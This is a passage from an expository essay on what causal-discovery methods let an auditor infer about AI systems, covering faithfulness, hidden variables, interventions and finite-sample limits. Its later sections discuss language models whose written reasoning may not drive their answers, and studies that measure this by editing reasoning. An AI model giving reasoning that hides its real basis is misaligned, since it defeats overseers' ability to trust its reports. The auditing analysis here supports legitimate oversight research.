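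Averages over random graphs may be a poor guide to a particular system. If every pair of variables is adjacent, the graph has no unshielded colliders, and its Markov equivalence class contains n! graphs, one for each ordering of the n variables. For ten variables, that is 3,628,800 graphs.

### What faithfulness adds

The theorem determines which graphs have identical rows, but an auditor may also be unable to rule out graphs with different rows. Suppose the true graph has a single arrow, a → b, and c is unconnected. It can produce any distribution in which c is independent of a and b together. Every graph with an arrow between a and b, in either direction, can produce all of these distributions, because its functions need not depend on any extra inputs. There are 2 such graphs with one arrow, 8 with two and 6 with three. The closure of a → b therefore contains 16 graphs from 6 classes.

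If a → b were the true graph, even unlimited data could not rule out 16 of the 25 graphs. The data could rule out graphs with too few arrows to produce the observed distribution, but not graphs whose extra arrows happen to have no effect. Janzing makes the same point about the n! graphs on n variables in which every pair is adjacent, since these can produce any distribution.

*Faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from exact cancellation or determinism. Under this assumption, a graph gets a tick for a distribution only if the distribution has exactly the independences that d-separation predicts. The closure of a → b then shrinks to one class of two graphs, a → b and b → a. The same comparison for the other types of graph gives these closures:

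| True graph | Graphs in its closure | Graphs in its closure, with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 25 | 1 |
| One arrow | 16 | 2 |
| Chain or fork | 9 | 3 |
| Collider | 7 | 1 |
| Three arrows | 6 | 6 |

Faithfulness matters most when the true graph has few arrows, because it lets the auditor treat an independence as evidence that an arrow is missing. Auditors often want to draw such conclusions, for example that an applicant's postcode has no influence on a credit score. Without faithfulness or a substitute, no amount of passively collected data would justify that conclusion.

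If faithfulness holds, the auditor can use the theorem to infer causal structure from observations. For each pair of variables, Verma and Pearl's algorithm looks for a set of other variables that separates them, and links the pair if there is none. Wherever a and c are not linked but share a neighbour b, it makes b a collider if the set that separated a and c did not include b. Finally, if pointing a remaining link one way would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider, the algorithm points it the other way.

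### Cancellation and XOR

Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel exactly. Suppose a credit-scoring network estimates an applicant's income y partly from the wealth x of the neighbourhood, and then computes a score z:

y = 2x + u

z = 3y − 6x + v

The noise terms u and v are independent of each other and of x. Substituting for y gives z = 3u + v, so the score is independent of neighbourhood wealth, even though the network uses neighbourhood wealth in both steps. The data have exactly the independences of the collider x → y ← z. An auditor who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that neighbourhood wealth has no effect on the score and that the score influences the income estimate, and could not detect either error from the data.

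Exact cancellation is usually considered very unlikely. Verma and Pearl cite a result by Peter Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, it has probability zero. This argument is convincing if the coefficients arise without regard to the outcome, but developers train networks to achieve particular outcomes. If they penalised any correlation between neighbourhood wealth and score, training could push the coefficients towards exactly this cancellation. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because a finite sample may not reveal the weak effect that remains.

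Exclusive or (XOR) is another exception. Let x and y be fair coin flips, and let z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the variables determine the third, yet every pair is independent. The PC algorithm, a faster relative of Verma and Pearl's procedure, starts by removing the link between every independent pair, so it would return a graph with no arrows. Janzing points out that z depends on each of its causes if both coins are biased, and that this is why people consider such cases unlikely. But computers often use fair random bits on purpose. Some encryption schemes combine a message with a random key by XOR so that the encrypted text is independent of the message.

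Unlike the cancellation, the XOR case is detectable. Nine graphs can produce the distribution (the three colliders and the six graphs with three arrows), but it is faithful to none of them. An auditor who tested all the independences would find that no graph matches them and could conclude that faithfulness had failed.

### Deterministic networks

Reading the leaning could not distinguish the scratchpad hypothesis from the by-product hypothesis because, in both, the text was a deterministic and perfect copy of the leaning. Their graphs are still not equivalent. The scratchpad graph is a chain from the leaning through the text to the answer, while the by-product graph is a fork from the leaning to both the text and the answer.

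Suppose instead that the text did not match the leaning in 5% of runs. Among runs where the text was "yes", the scratchpad hypothesis would predict 90% "yes" answers whatever the leaning was. The by-product hypothesis would predict 90% when the leaning was yes and 10% when it was no. The predictions differ only in runs where the text and the leaning disagree, and perfect copying produces no such runs.

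Janzing gives the general case as an exercise: if a determines b exactly in the chain a → b → c, the distribution is not faithful. The chain already makes a and c independent given b. But b is also constant given a, and a constant is independent of everything, so b and c are independent given a. In the language-model example, the PC algorithm would use one of these independences to remove the link between leaning and answer, and the other to remove the link between text and answer. This would leave the answer with no causes, even though it matches the text 90% of the time.

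In a neural network with no random components, the input determines every internal activation. If we fix the input, the activations are constant, and independence tests suggest a graph with no arrows. If we vary the input, the activations vary together but are independent given the input. The tests then suggest that the input affects every unit directly and that no unit affects any other, even though overwriting one unit could change many units downstream. A language model that samples its words at random adds noise between one word and the next, but not between its layers.

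Independence tests also can't show which layer holds a piece of information. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, considers a non-constant variable that can be computed from x alone or from y alone. It is independent of x given y and of y given x, but it is not independent of x and y together. This violates a rule called *intersection*, which guarantees that each variable has only one smallest set of other variables that makes the rest irrelevant to predicting it. Suppose we can compute the position of the simulated mouse from layer 4 alone or from layer 5 alone. Either layer then makes the other irrelevant to predicting the position, so we can't use the tests to determine which one the network uses as its map.

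Boege shows that the intersection property holds for x and y if only constants can be computed both from x alone and from y alone. Successive layers of a deterministic network generally fail this condition. If the network computes layer 5 from layer 4, any function of layer 5 is also a function of layer 4.

The wiring would be easy to recover if every unit had its own independent noise. In a simple layered network, units in the same layer have no arrows between them, and each unit receives arrows from several units in the layer before. If the inputs vary independently, every arrow is then part of an unshielded collider. Verma and Pearl's theorem implies that no other graph has the same independences, so they would determine every arrow. Without noise, determinism creates extra independences, and the ones that reveal the wiring are hard to distinguish from them.

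### Independence patterns and their lattice

XOR and perfect copying are examples of a more general mismatch between independence patterns and graphs. Boege, Bolt and Studený (2024), in *Self-adhesivity in lattices of abstract conditional independence models*, count 22 patterns of independence that three discrete variables can have. The 11 classes of graphs account for 11 of them. The other 11 match no graph:

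| Pairs that are independent | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, whether or not we know the third variable | 3 | a log entry with a separate noisy record of each of two independent events |
| Two pairs, but only if we don't know the third variable | 3 | XOR of a fair key and a biased message |
| All three pairs, but only if we don't know the third variable | 1 | XOR of two fair coins |
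| Two pairs, but only if we know the third variable | 3 | text that copies the leaning, with a noisy answer |
| All three pairs, but only if we know the third variable | 1 | three copies of one coin flip |

Boege and colleagues use formal concept analysis to describe such patterns of independence. The independences shared by any two patterns also form a pattern, so the patterns form a lattice. As in attribute exploration, a list of implications can describe the whole lattice. The description uses a Galois connection between implications and patterns, in which an implication is compatible with every pattern that doesn't violate it.

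For three variables, there are six possible independence statements and so 64 sets of statements. Only 22 of these sets satisfy the following rule under all six ways of assigning the names a, b and c to the variables: if a is independent of b, and independent of c given b, then a is also independent of c, and independent of b given c. An auditor who has established the two premises can skip the tests for the two conclusions.

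With four variables there are 24 statements and almost 17 million sets of them. Two types of rule reduce these sets to 26,424 patterns, and five more types reduce them to 22,108. Boege and colleagues then derive further rules by joining a set of variables to a copy of itself, and these leave 20,968. Discrete variables can have at most this many patterns, while the graphs fall into only 185 classes. For five variables, they estimate that the basic rules alone leave about 12 trillion patterns.

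The mismatch extends beyond discrete variables. *Smoothness of Gaussian conditional independence models* (2009) lists 53 types of conditional independence pattern for four Gaussian variables, counting patterns that differ only in the variables' names as one type. Of these types, 11 correspond to undirected graphs and 10 more to directed graphs without cycles.

If a pattern of independences matches no graph, the auditor at least knows that something is wrong. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) addresses how to check whether a given list of independences has a causal explanation. d-separation quickly determines which independences follow from one graph, but *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) shows that no algorithm can always determine which ones follow when a distribution has to fit two graphs at once.

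One can also record independences without drawing a graph. Amini, Aragam and Zhou (2022), in *A non-graphical representation of conditional independence via the neighbourhood lattice*, take each variable in turn and group the sets of other variables by which of their members matter for predicting it. They can read off every independence from these groups. Their method requires weaker assumptions than faithfulness, but it still requires intersection, which perfect copying violates. It also requires the converse, *composition*, which XOR violates. Composition means that if a is independent of b and of c separately, it is independent of the two together. Even when these assumptions hold, the method does not determine the direction of causation.

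### Non-Gaussian noise

The graphs a → b and b → a are Markov equivalent, so the auditor needs an assumption about the functions or the noise to choose between them. One limitation of independence tests, according to Janzing, is that they show only whether two variables are dependent, not what the dependence looks like.

Suppose the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise. Let a be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let b = a + n, where n is also −1 or +1 with equal probability. Then b is −2, 0 or 2. If b were the cause, a would be a multiple of b plus noise independent of b. The only multiple that leaves noise uncorrelated with b is b/2, so the noise would have to be a − b/2. This is 0 when b is −2 or 2, but −1 or +1 when b is 0. The noise therefore depends on b, so the linear model works only from a to b.

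If a and n were Gaussian with equal variance, the backward model would work too. The remainder a − b/2 would again be uncorrelated with b, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Gaussian noise is the exception. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s that if two sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

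Shohei Shimizu and colleagues extended this approach to whole graphs in 2006. If all relationships are linear, the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes, the distribution determines every coefficient and the direction of every arrow. All 25 graphs on three variables can then be told apart, provided every arrow has a non-zero coefficient. The method doesn't require faithfulness, so with non-Gaussian noise it would recover the coefficients 2, 3 and −6 in the credit-scoring example despite the cancellation.

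The method's assumptions allow a much narrower set of hypotheses. Neural networks are mostly non-linear, and a deterministic network has no internal noise for the method to use. The assumptions can also lead to a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly. In the example with −1 and +1, suppose b is actually the cause, so that a takes the sign of b, and a coin flip decides a when b is 0. This simple mechanism produces exactly the same distribution as b = a + n. The auditor who assumed linearity would choose a → b, and could discover the mistake only by intervening, for example by setting b to 2. Then a would always be +1, whereas if a → b were correct, it would be +1 only half the time.

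## What do hidden variables and interventions change?

A language model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer, always in that order. When an auditor knows the order of the recorded variables and no hidden variable influences two of them, passive observation can separate any two graphs that fit the order, because Markov equivalent graphs always differ in the direction of at least one arrow. Ansanelli and colleagues prove this and add that observation also suffices if there are hidden common causes but no recorded variable influences another. Observation fails only when the auditor has to allow for both hidden common causes and influences between recorded variables.

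An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to allow for both, because nearly all of the computation is hidden. The auditor also needs each variable to describe a specific moment. If an agent repeatedly reads and rewrites a memory file, the file and the agent's actions influence each other, so a single variable for the file would put a cycle in the graph. Using a separate variable for the file at each moment avoids this.

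### Dominance

Suppose two causal structures have the same visible variables but different hidden ones. One *dominates* the other if it can produce every distribution of the visible variables that the other can, however many values those variables take. If each dominates the other, observations alone can't tell them apart.

This is the closure order of the signature table, in which the closure of a structure consists of the structures that dominate it. So data that refute a structure also refute every structure it dominates.

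For two visible variables in a fixed order, there are four possibilities: no link, an arrow, a hidden common cause, or both an arrow and a hidden common cause. Each of the last three can produce every possible distribution, so the auditor can rule out "no link" but none of the others.

Three visible variables allow eight sets of arrows that respect the order and nine patterns of hidden common causes, for a total of 72 structures. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) sorts these into 15 classes that observation can separate. Independences alone identify ten of the classes, and the structures in the other five impose inequalities on the distribution of the visible variables.

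Four visible variables allow 7,232 causal structures, and nobody has finished sorting them into the classes that passive data can tell apart. But independences alone identify fewer than 10% of the classes, and at least 85% involve inequality constraints. An algorithm that tests only independences, such as PC, therefore misses many distinctions that passive data could reveal.

Several structures usually fit the same data. Pearl recommends choosing those lowest in the dominance order, because they are the easiest to refute. Ansanelli and colleagues note that preferring faithful structures is a special case of this rule.

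### An inequality that hidden causes must satisfy

We can work out one of these inequalities by hand. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a language model gets the question "Is 17 prime?" or "Is 21 prime?". An auditor wants to test the hypothesis that the question influences the answer only through the written reasoning, while a hidden random state influences both the reasoning and the answer. This structure, known as the *instrumental scenario*, implies no independences. Even among runs with the same written reasoning, the question can help predict the answer, because that reasoning may come from one hidden state when the question is about 17 and from another when it is about 21.

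Now suppose that in 90% of runs on either question, the model writes only "Let me check the divisors" and then answers correctly. Under the hypothesis, the answer that would follow this stock phrase depends on the hidden state and not on the question. Let p be the probability of a hidden state that would lead to "yes". Then the stock phrase followed by "yes" can occur in at most a share p of the runs about 17, and the stock phrase followed by "no" in at most a share 1 − p of the runs about 21. So

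P(stock phrase, yes | 17) + P(stock phrase, no | 21) ≤ 1.

The observed sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the question must also reach the answer by some other route.

This is one of Pearl's instrumental inequalities, which apply even when every variable has only two values. The Bonet inequalities add restrictions when there are three or more questions. But inequalities can miss weaker violations. If the model used the stock phrase in only 40% of runs, the sum would be 0.8, and this inequality would not refute the hypothesis.

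### Interventions when nothing is hidden

Interventions add columns to the signature table. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, work out which graphs remain indistinguishable when there are no hidden common causes. An intervention deletes every arrow into the variables it sets and leaves the other arrows alone. For a given list of experiments, two graphs are indistinguishable exactly when both of these hold:

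- they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders;
- for each experiment, they still have the same adjacencies as each other once we delete the arrows into the variables it sets.

The chain a → b → c, the fork a ← b → c and the reversed chain a ← b ← c are Markov equivalent. If the auditor sets b, only c responds in the chain, both a and c respond in the fork, and only a responds in the reversed chain. This one experiment, together with passive observation, distinguishes all three. If the auditor sets a instead, the chain keeps both links, while the fork and the reversed chain each keep only the link between b and c. The auditor can recognise the chain but can't tell the fork from the reversed chain.

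The theorem requires that every variable be left alone in at least one experiment. An auditor who only ever sets a can't distinguish b → a from no link, because setting a deletes that arrow. The auditor can fix this by adding passive observation, or by setting a in one experiment and b in another.

Hauser and Bühlmann also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability density. Exact copying violates both this assumption and faithfulness. They conjecture that the result holds without the density assumption.

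### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung of Pearl's ladder almost never settle every question on the rung above, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. "Almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

Observations alone never determine what interventions would do. If the recorded variables depend on one another, we can build another model with the same distribution, in which a single hidden cause sets all of them and there are no arrows between them. In that model, setting one variable never changes another. Variables that look independent may also affect one another. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery look like two unrelated coin flips, yet giving everyone the treatment would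 raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

A description sufficient to answer every observational question can lack much of the information needed to answer interventional ones. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of models with n variables in which a description of constant length is enough for every observational question, but answering every interventional question takes on the order of n² bits, which grows at the same rate as the number of pairs of variables.

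The word "almost" matters for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, because experiments sometimes do determine every counterfactual. This happens, for example, when X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it exactly. Such cases are rare among randomly drawn models but common in software.

When a model has hidden randomness, experiments can again fail to settle counterfactual claims. Suppose a language model answers "yes" half the time, whatever text the auditor inserts. The text might have no effect on the answer. Or a hidden coin flip might decide on each run whether the answer agrees with the text or contradicts it, in which case changing the text would change the answer every time. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same pair of models, with a treatment in place of the text, to show that experiments can leave opposite counterfactual claims unresolved. In *A Topological Perspective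 on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove for a topological version of the theorem that knowing the order of events doesn't generally help. Rerunning the language model with different text and the same random seed would settle this case, but that requires controlling the hidden variable.

### Marginalized graphs

When some variables are hidden, some structures remain indistinguishable no matter how the auditor probes the visible variables. A 2024 theorem by Ansanelli and colleagues identifies these structures using two methods the statistician Robin Evans developed for simplifying graphs.

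- *Bypassing*: if a hidden variable has causes, draw an arrow from each cause to each of the hidden variable's effects, then delete the arrows into the hidden variable.
- *Absorbing*: once no hidden variable has causes, delete any hidden variable whose effects are all effects of another remaining hidden variable.

Bypassing a hidden variable changes nothing observable because its value depends only on its causes and its own noise. After the change, its effects depend directly on those causes and on the hidden variable, which now carries only the noise. Together, these inputs determine the old value, so the effects can behave as before. Absorbing works because the remaining hidden variable can include the deleted one's value as an extra component. This assumes no limit on how many values a hidden variable can take.

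These steps leave the arrows between visible variables and the groups of visible variables that share a hidden cause. Together they form the *marginalized graph*, or mDAG. A hidden variable with only one effect doesn't appear in it, because it acts as noise on that effect.

By the theorem, probing the visible variables can separate two structures exactly when their mDAGs differ. The theorem assumes that the order in time is fixed and that an intervention sends the same value of a variable to all of its effects. Ansanelli and colleagues leave open whether sending different values to different effects could reveal more, though they believe it could not.

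The mDAG is recoverable because an auditor could record each variable's natural value and then replace it before it influences anything else. The replacements block every route between two variables that passes through a third visible variable. If the natural value of b still depends on the value the auditor gave to a, the mDAG must have an arrow from a to b. If the natural values of several variables vary from run to run but always agree, whatever the replacements are, a single hidden cause must reach all of them. Any arrow or shared cause can therefore produce data that a structure without it could not match.

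Under this kind of access, one structure dominates another exactly when its mDAG contains every arrow and shared cause in the other's. A cause shared by three variables also counts as shared by each pair. For three visible variables in a fixed order, interventions can therefore tell all 72 structures apart, while observation alone sorts them into only 15 classes.

Weaker experiments separate just as many structures:

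| What the auditor does to each visible variable in a run | Example |
|---|---|
| Records it, then replaces it | asks patients whether they would choose a drug, then assigns the drug or a placebo at random |
| Records it or replaces it, but not both | assigns the drug or a placebo without asking |
| Records it or sets it to one permitted value | asks some smokers to stop, but asks nobody to start |

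In the two weaker schemes, the auditor has to cover every combination of recorded and replaced variables across runs. These schemes don't reveal everything about the probabilities, but they determine the mDAG equally well. An auditor who could delete a model's reasoning but not rewrite it could therefore still tell apart the same structures, provided they could also set each of the other variables to one value.

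The auditor also has to compare the experiments with one another. Evans had concluded that some pairs of mDAGs are indistinguishable because each can match the other's results in any single experiment. Ansanelli and colleagues show that the results taken together can distinguish them. Suppose a, b and c agree perfectly when nobody intervenes, and b and c still agree when the auditor sets a. One hidden cause of all three explains both results. In another structure, no hidden cause affects all three variables, and they can agree perfectly only if b copies a. Setting a would then break the agreement between b and c. This structure can explain each result separately, but only with different functions and noise, and both results come from the same system.

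### Removing a hidden mediator

Suppose a hidden variable M carries information from a system's input X to its action Y, so that the graph is X → M → Y. Bypassing M adds the arrow X → Y and deletes X → M. M is now only noise on Y, so the mDAG is X → Y. If there are a thousand hidden stages between input and action, bypassing them one after another gives the same result.

So no way of recording or setting X and Y can show whether the mediator exists. Ansanelli and colleagues don't apply their theorem to AI systems, but it directly implies that the giant table of driving directions could match the street map on ordinary rides and under every intervention on journeys and turns.

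This conclusion depends on placing no limit on the mediator's number of states. A mediator with only two states can't pass on which of three inputs the system received, so if the action always reveals the input, the auditor can rule out a two-state mediator.

A hidden mediator with two observed effects can leave a trace in the data. Suppose X → M, M → Y and M → Z. If we leave M out of the graph, X has arrows to both Y and Z, but M is still their shared hidden cause. If M is noisy, Y and Z may still be dependent after we fix X. If M is a deterministic function of X, this dependence disappears.

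### Does written reasoning influence the answer?

We now add the question Q to the earlier hypotheses about the written reasoning T and the answer A, and compare them with a third.

- *Text only* (the scratchpad hypothesis): Q → T → A.
- *Hidden computation* (by-product or afterthought): Q causes a hidden computation H, which causes both T and A. T has no effect on A.
- *Both routes*: the same hidden computation, with an added arrow T → A.

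If we bypass H, the hidden-computation hypothesis has the arrows Q → T and Q → A, plus a hidden cause shared by T and A. This structure can produce any distribution of questions, texts and answers, because the shared cause could be a list that gives one text and one answer for every possible question, drawn jointly with the probabilities needed to match the distribution. The model then looks up the question and outputs the text and answer listed for it.

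| | Watching | Editing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Once we know the text, the question doesn't help us predict the answer | The answer varies with the inserted text just as it did with the model's own text |
| Hidden computation | Any distribution is possible | The answer doesn't depend on the inserted text |
| Both routes | Any distribution is possible | The answer may or may not depend on the inserted text |

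Passive data can therefore refute the text-only hypothesis, as it did when correct answers followed the stock phrase, but it can never refute the hidden-computation hypothesis. This makes Pearl's rule of choosing the lowest structure questionable here. When the text copies the hidden conclusion perfectly, both hypotheses fit, and the rule selects text only because hidden computation can produce every distribution that text only can. An auditor who followed the rule would take the model's reasoning at face value because of a general preference for refutable structures.

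Editing the text makes the comparison fairer, because each hypothesis now forbids something that the other allows.

No result can refute the both-routes hypothesis, which dominates the other two under every kind of access to Q, T and A. An auditor can therefore show that the text influences the answer, but not that it is the only influence. An unchanged rate of "yes" answers doesn't prove that the text has no influence either, because the text could have opposite effects depending on a hidden coin flip, and these could cancel out.

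*Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies a similar classification to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, both since overtaken by newer models. It distinguishes a causal chain, a common cause, a fully connected structure, and *isolation*, in which the answer depends only on the question. It also notes that language models are always fully connected to some extent, because they generate each word from all the words before it. The arrow from text to answer is therefore part of the design, but how much the model uses it is an open question. The study uses statistical significance to infer the most likely structure for each task. This is a reasonable way to identify links strong enough to detect, but a link that misses the significance threshold may still exist.

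*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests the link by editing the model's reasoning on logical deduction, arithmetic and keeping track of nested brackets. For each problem the model solved correctly, the researchers create up to five altered versions of its reasoning. Each version has an error at a different step and omits everything after that step. They then measure the effect on the answer and look for the point where errors have the most influence, which they call the *reasoning horizon*.

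Cutting the later steps prevents the model from correcting the error in writing, but it also removes whatever those steps would have contributed. Isolating the error's effect therefore requires comparing the altered text with correct text that stops at the same point. Using only problems the model solved keeps ordinary failures out of the results, but the conclusion then applies only to those problems, and the model may have been able to answer many of them without writing any steps.

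*Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and lets the model rewrite the later steps before it answers. This measures the step's total influence, including any influence through the later steps. But if the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the inserted step, or read it and rejected it.

The rewritten text can help tell these hypotheses apart. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning and counts the response as faithful if the model points out the flaw and corrects it, or if it gives a wrong answer that follows from the flaw. If the model reaches the right answer without acknowledging the flaw, RFEval calls this a *silent correction* and counts it as unfaithful. A silent correction is evidence against the text-only hypothesis, because the inserted text led to a different answer and the right one must have come by another route. It doesn't establish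 that the text had no influence, since the model may have noticed the flaw and corrected it without writing that down.

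## Which conclusions can finite data confirm, and which can it only refute?

Suppose a hiring model repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman who are equally qualified, and its developer claims that it picks the man exactly half the time. If it picks the man in 5,400 of 10,000 cases, the claim is almost certainly false. If it picks him in 5,020, an auditor still can't confirm the claim, because a true rate of 50.1% would produce that result just as easily. More data would reveal smaller biases, but no finite amount could rule out every bias.

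The earlier comparisons of causal graphs mostly assumed that the auditor knew the exact distribution of the recorded variables. With a finite sample, the auditor has to accept some risk of error. This section covers which conclusions the auditor can draw while keeping that risk below a chosen limit.

### Verifiable and refutable claims

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a claim *verifiable* if, for every error rate α above zero, some method meets two conditions:

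- if the claim is false, the method declares it true with probability at most α, at every sample size;
- if the claim is true, the probability that the method declares it true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A claim is *refutable* if its negation is verifiable. A question is *decidable in the limit* if some method converges to the right answer, whatever it is, even if there is no bound on the method's errors along the way.

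Their main theorem, for independent samples from a fixed distribution, is that a claim is verifiable exactly when it is *open*. A claim is open if, whenever a distribution satisfies it, every distribution close enough to that one does too. Two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to the events an observer can check.

The hypothesis that the rate is exactly half is not open. Suppose that when the true rate is 50%, a method has a 90% chance of declaring the hiring model unbiased after 10,000 choices. If the true rate were 50.001%, the results would look almost the same, so the method would wrongly declare the model unbiased about 90% of the time.

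"More than half" is open, and Genin and Kelly's proof gives a way to verify it. The auditor declares a bias towards men once men's share of the choices exceeds half by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For α = 5%, the margin is 9.3 percentage points after 1,000 choices and 0.4 points after a million. The chances of error at all sample sizes add up to no more than 5%, so the auditor can check after every choice without exceeding that limit.

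The developer's claim becomes verifiable if it includes a tolerance, such as "between 49% and 51%". If the true rate lies inside that range, enough data will confirm the claim.

### Constrained structures on finite data

The text-only hypothesis about a language model (question → text → answer) requires that the question not help predict the answer once we know the text. The both-routes hypothesis, which dominates the text-only one, doesn't require this.

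An independence is an exact equality, like the 50% rate, and under the both-routes hypothesis the violation can be arbitrarily small. Genin and Kelly don't discuss causal graphs, but their theorem implies that, for variables with finitely many values, data can refute the text-only hypothesis and can never verify that the independence holds.

Finite data can more readily confirm inequalities. In the earlier stock phrase example, two probabilities could add up to at most 1. If their true sum is 0.8, enough data will show that it is below 1. When a structure requires only inequalities, and all of them hold by some margin, an auditor can confirm that the structure *could* have produced the distribution. The auditor still can't confirm that it did, because any structure that dominates it could have produced the same distribution.

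Faithfulness, the assumption that every independence comes from the graph, rules out some of these alternatives, but only when we know the exact distribution. The same theorem gives the following results for the classes of graphs on three variables:

| Claim, assuming faithfulness | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has no arrows | no | yes |
| The graph is a chain or fork with b in the middle | no | no |
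| The graph has three arrows | yes | no |

A chain can come arbitrarily close to having no arrows, and a graph with three arrows can come arbitrarily close to being a chain, but which class is correct is still decidable in the limit. One method treats a correlation as zero when its measured size is below n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. Sampling error shrinks faster than this threshold, so the method eventually classifies true zeros correctly. The threshold also eventually falls below any nonzero correlation, though for a correlation of 0.01 this takes about 100 million samples.

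### Sample sizes for weak links

Other tests need fewer samples, but the number needed still grows quickly as the link gets weaker. For normally distributed variables, a common test converts the measured correlation r into Fisher's z, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Its standard deviation across datasets of n samples is about 1/√(n − 3).

A test at the 5% level reports a link when z is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To detect a real link 80% of the time, the true value of z has to be another 0.84 standard deviations away, or 2.80 in total. The required sample size is therefore

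n ≈ 3 + (2.80/z)².

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 (z ≈ 0.1003) takes about 783 samples. Each tenfold drop in the correlation multiplies the required sample size by about 100, so a correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,500 samples and one of 0.001 takes about 7.8 million.

We can also calculate how many samples it takes to confirm that a link is negligible. If two variables are uncorrelated, about 3,400 samples give an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, that their correlation lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

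### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A method is *pointwise consistent* if, for each distribution, its chance of a wrong answer tends to zero as the sample grows. The sample size it needs may depend on the distribution, which the auditor doesn't know. A method that guessed at random until it had a billion samples could still be pointwise consistent. For any chosen error limit, a *uniformly consistent* method has a single sample size that keeps the chance of error below that limit for all distributions, apart from effects smaller than a chosen size.

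Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that when there may be hidden common causes, assuming faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests for causal effects but not uniformly consistent ones. The result covers any test that sometimes reaches a conclusion, including Bayesian tests.

Their example is smoking and disease, but the same numbers can describe a language model. Suppose an auditor records the length of the model's reasoning and the quality of its answers, but not the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty lengthens the reasoning, with a coefficient of 0.9, and lowers the quality, with a coefficient of −0.8. Longer reasoning raises the quality by b. If all three variables have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between length and quality is

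b + 0.9 × (−0.8) = b − 0.72.

Faithfulness excludes b = 0.72, where the correlation is exactly zero, but allows b = 0.73, where the correlation is 0.01. The auditor would need about 78,500 samples to detect a correlation that small reliably. With far fewer, the auditor would usually find no correlation, apply faithfulness, and conclude that longer reasoning has no effect, although it has a large one. At b = 0.721, the auditor would need 7.8 million samples. For any sample size, some value of b is close enough to 0.72 to cause the same error.

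If the auditor finds a correlation, the test returns "no conclusion", because a hidden common cause could explain the correlation. So the only conclusion the test can reach here is "no effect", and that conclusion has no guaranteed error bound.

Robins and colleagues prove that uniformly consistent tests do exist if the auditor records difficulty on a fixed scale with finitely many levels or assigns the length of the reasoning at random. They add that measuring every common cause may not be enough if the number of levels grows with the sample size.

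Uncertainty about the order of the variables can have the same effect even when nothing is hidden. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) credit Robins and colleagues with the corresponding result for Markov equivalence classes in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. In the earlier credit-scoring example, the direct effect of neighbourhood wealth on the score was −6, which exactly cancelled its effect through estimated income. Suppose the direct effect is −5.9 instead, and all the variables are Gaussian with unit noise. Faithfulness now holds, but the correlation between wealth and score is only 0.03. An auditor with data on 1,000 applicants would fail to detect it about 83% of the time, and would then draw the same wrong arrows as before.

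### Strong faithfulness

One reply is to assume that such near-cancellations don't happen. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, define *λ-strong-faithfulness* for Gaussian variables. It requires the correlation between two variables to be larger than λ in size unless the graph implies that they are independent, and it requires the same of partial correlations, which measure what remains between two variables after accounting for others. They prove that if no variables are hidden, then under this assumption a uniformly consistent test exists for any Markov equivalence class, however small λ is.

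The assumption excludes a lot. In the reasoning-length example, λ = 0.1 would exclude every value of b from 0.62 to 0.82. The assumption also excludes weak arrows, which can matter even when the auditor has no interest in them. In the content-filter example, the auditor used the fact that rudeness and links both cause flagging to infer that flagging causes deletion. If rudeness has only a slight influence on flagging, the auditor may not detect it, and then the data can't establish which of flagging and deletion causes the other, however strongly the two are related.

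In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how often strong faithfulness fails. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting and drew the strength of every arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. The last column below gives their results for graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable. The sample sizes come from the formula above and apply to a single test without conditioning.

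| λ | Samples needed to detect a correlation of λ | Graphs that violate λ-strong-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 78,500 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 7.8 million | about 70% |

An auditor who chooses a large λ needs only a small sample, but the assumption is probably false. A smaller λ is more plausible but requires far more data, and even at λ = 0.001 the assumption fails for most of these graphs.

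Exact cancellations have probability zero, but near-cancellations are common because there are many chances for one. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 sets of other variables to condition on, which makes 11,520 correlations. A near-cancellation occurs whenever one of these is close to zero even though the graph doesn't force it to be zero.

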